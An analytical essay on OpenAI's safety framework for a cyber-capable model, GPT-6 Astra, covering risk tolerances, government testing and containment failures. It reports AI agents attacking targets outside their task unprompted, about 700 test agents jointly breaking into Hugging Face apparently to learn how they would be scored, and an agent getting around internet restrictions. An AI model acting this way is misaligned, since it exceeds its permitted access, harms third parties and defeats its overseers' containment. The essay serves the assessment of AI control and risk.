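OpenAI's framework has two capability thresholds for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the company's decision, on 1 September 2026, to name GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the higher one, Critical. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow. The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities.

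The framework required OpenAI to act before the release. The SaferAI study quotes OpenAI's commitment to "halt further development" at the Critical level until suitable safeguards are in place. Reuters reported in August that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On this public record, OpenAI appears to have done roughly what it promised. But OpenAI decides when the controls are good enough, so even the finding that it kept its commitment rests partly on the company's word.

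*Stated tolerance.* OpenAI's definition of severe harm comes with no acceptable probability.

*Implied tolerance.* The framework also sets no maximum for the share of attacks that its safeguards may miss. An assessor would have to guess, and reasonable guesses are far apart:

| Input | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Capable attackers who try each year | 10 | 1,000 |
| Share that the safeguards miss | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
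| Chance that the model's help leads to severe harm | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Yearly chance of severe harm | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 |

These figures are illustrative, not estimates of Astra's risk. The results differ by a factor of a million, and the British limit of 1 in 5,000 lies between them.

*Baseline.* An assessor should ask whether OpenAI invoked the clause that lets it relax its safeguards after a competitor's release. If it did, the argument for releasing Astra would cover only marginal risk.

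*Peers and other industries.* OpenAI does well against its peers here, since Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Meta's framework, in the 2025 version that the Future of Life Institute compared, requires the company to stop development if a model can "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario. This duty is less strict than it sounds, because it may no longer apply once another model can do the same. A harder test, taken from aviation, is whether the public would still be protected if one safeguard failed completely.

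*Evidence for the safeguards.* The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has published results from testing an early version of Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs the model completed an attack on targets outside its task without being asked to. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%.

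The released model has its classifiers on, so 29.2% is not the rate that users should expect. But Astra's classifiers could miss only about a fifth as many attacks as the earlier model's classifiers if the rate of successful attacks in this simulation is to stay the same. An assessor would need the results of the same test with the classifiers on, and some evidence that the classifiers and the model's own refusals don't fail for the same reason.

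Astra's safeguards therefore cannot be judged sufficient or insufficient by the British criterion. OpenAI could narrow the range considerably by publishing how often skilled testers got past the safeguards and how many attempts they made. The number of attackers is harder to establish, and governments probably know more about it than OpenAI does.

### What the Hugging Face incident showed

OpenAI had a different kind of failure seven weeks before the release, when AI agents it was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a real company whose site developers use to share AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The attacking agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score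 them.

OpenAI could have carried out every duty in its framework and still had the break-in. For models at the lower threshold, High, the framework concentrates on safeguards before release, when a company is still testing the model. A single break-in also falls far short of the framework's definition of severe harm. Axios reported in August that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, which suggests that it saw a fault in the rules and not just in how staff had applied them.

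Even if the Illinois law had been in force, it might not have covered the incident either. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", but most of the definition requires a death, an injury or harm on the scale of a catastrophe. Otherwise, the break-in would count only if a model had deceived its developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The promise in the White House accord is much easier to apply. Models that break into another company have accessed technical systems in unintended ways, so a signatory whose models did this would have broken its promise.

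Whether OpenAI's containment was sufficient depends on the goal. If the goal was to keep models under test out of other people's computers, one incident is strong evidence against it. If the containment had failed in only 1 test in 10,000, and OpenAI had run 100 tests, the chance of seeing any failure would have been about 1%. It is far more likely that the true failure rate was higher. This goal also comes from outside the company, because breaking into computers is illegal regardless of who wrote the safety policy, and the containment did not meet it.

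The incident is much weaker evidence of whether Astra's safeguards would stop a criminal from causing severe harm. Those safeguards filter requests from customers, while the failure in July involved agents under test and no malicious user. An assessor who counted the break-in as proof against the public release would be confusing the protections used in testing with those applied to customers.

It does affect how assessors should build their risk models. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of joining an attack, the expected number would have been about one, and 700 joining would have been practically impossible. But the agents communicated, so their behaviour was correlated. An estimate that treats many copies of one model as independent can be wrong by a very large factor.

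The SaferAI team had pointed to this weakness seven months earlier. Companies' plans for assuring that they could keep control of their models had a median score of 6%, the lowest in the study's section on reducing risks. OpenAI scored highest of the 12 companies, at 50%, on the related criterion of setting standards for such assurance. A low score could thus indicate a gap, but the top-ranked company had not necessarily closed it.

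After an agent in training got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the next version of Astra, which did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. With these decisions, OpenAI in effect admitted that its existing safeguards were not enough, even though it had no outside benchmark to compare them with.

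Comparing OpenAI with its closest competitor would not have revealed the problem. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.
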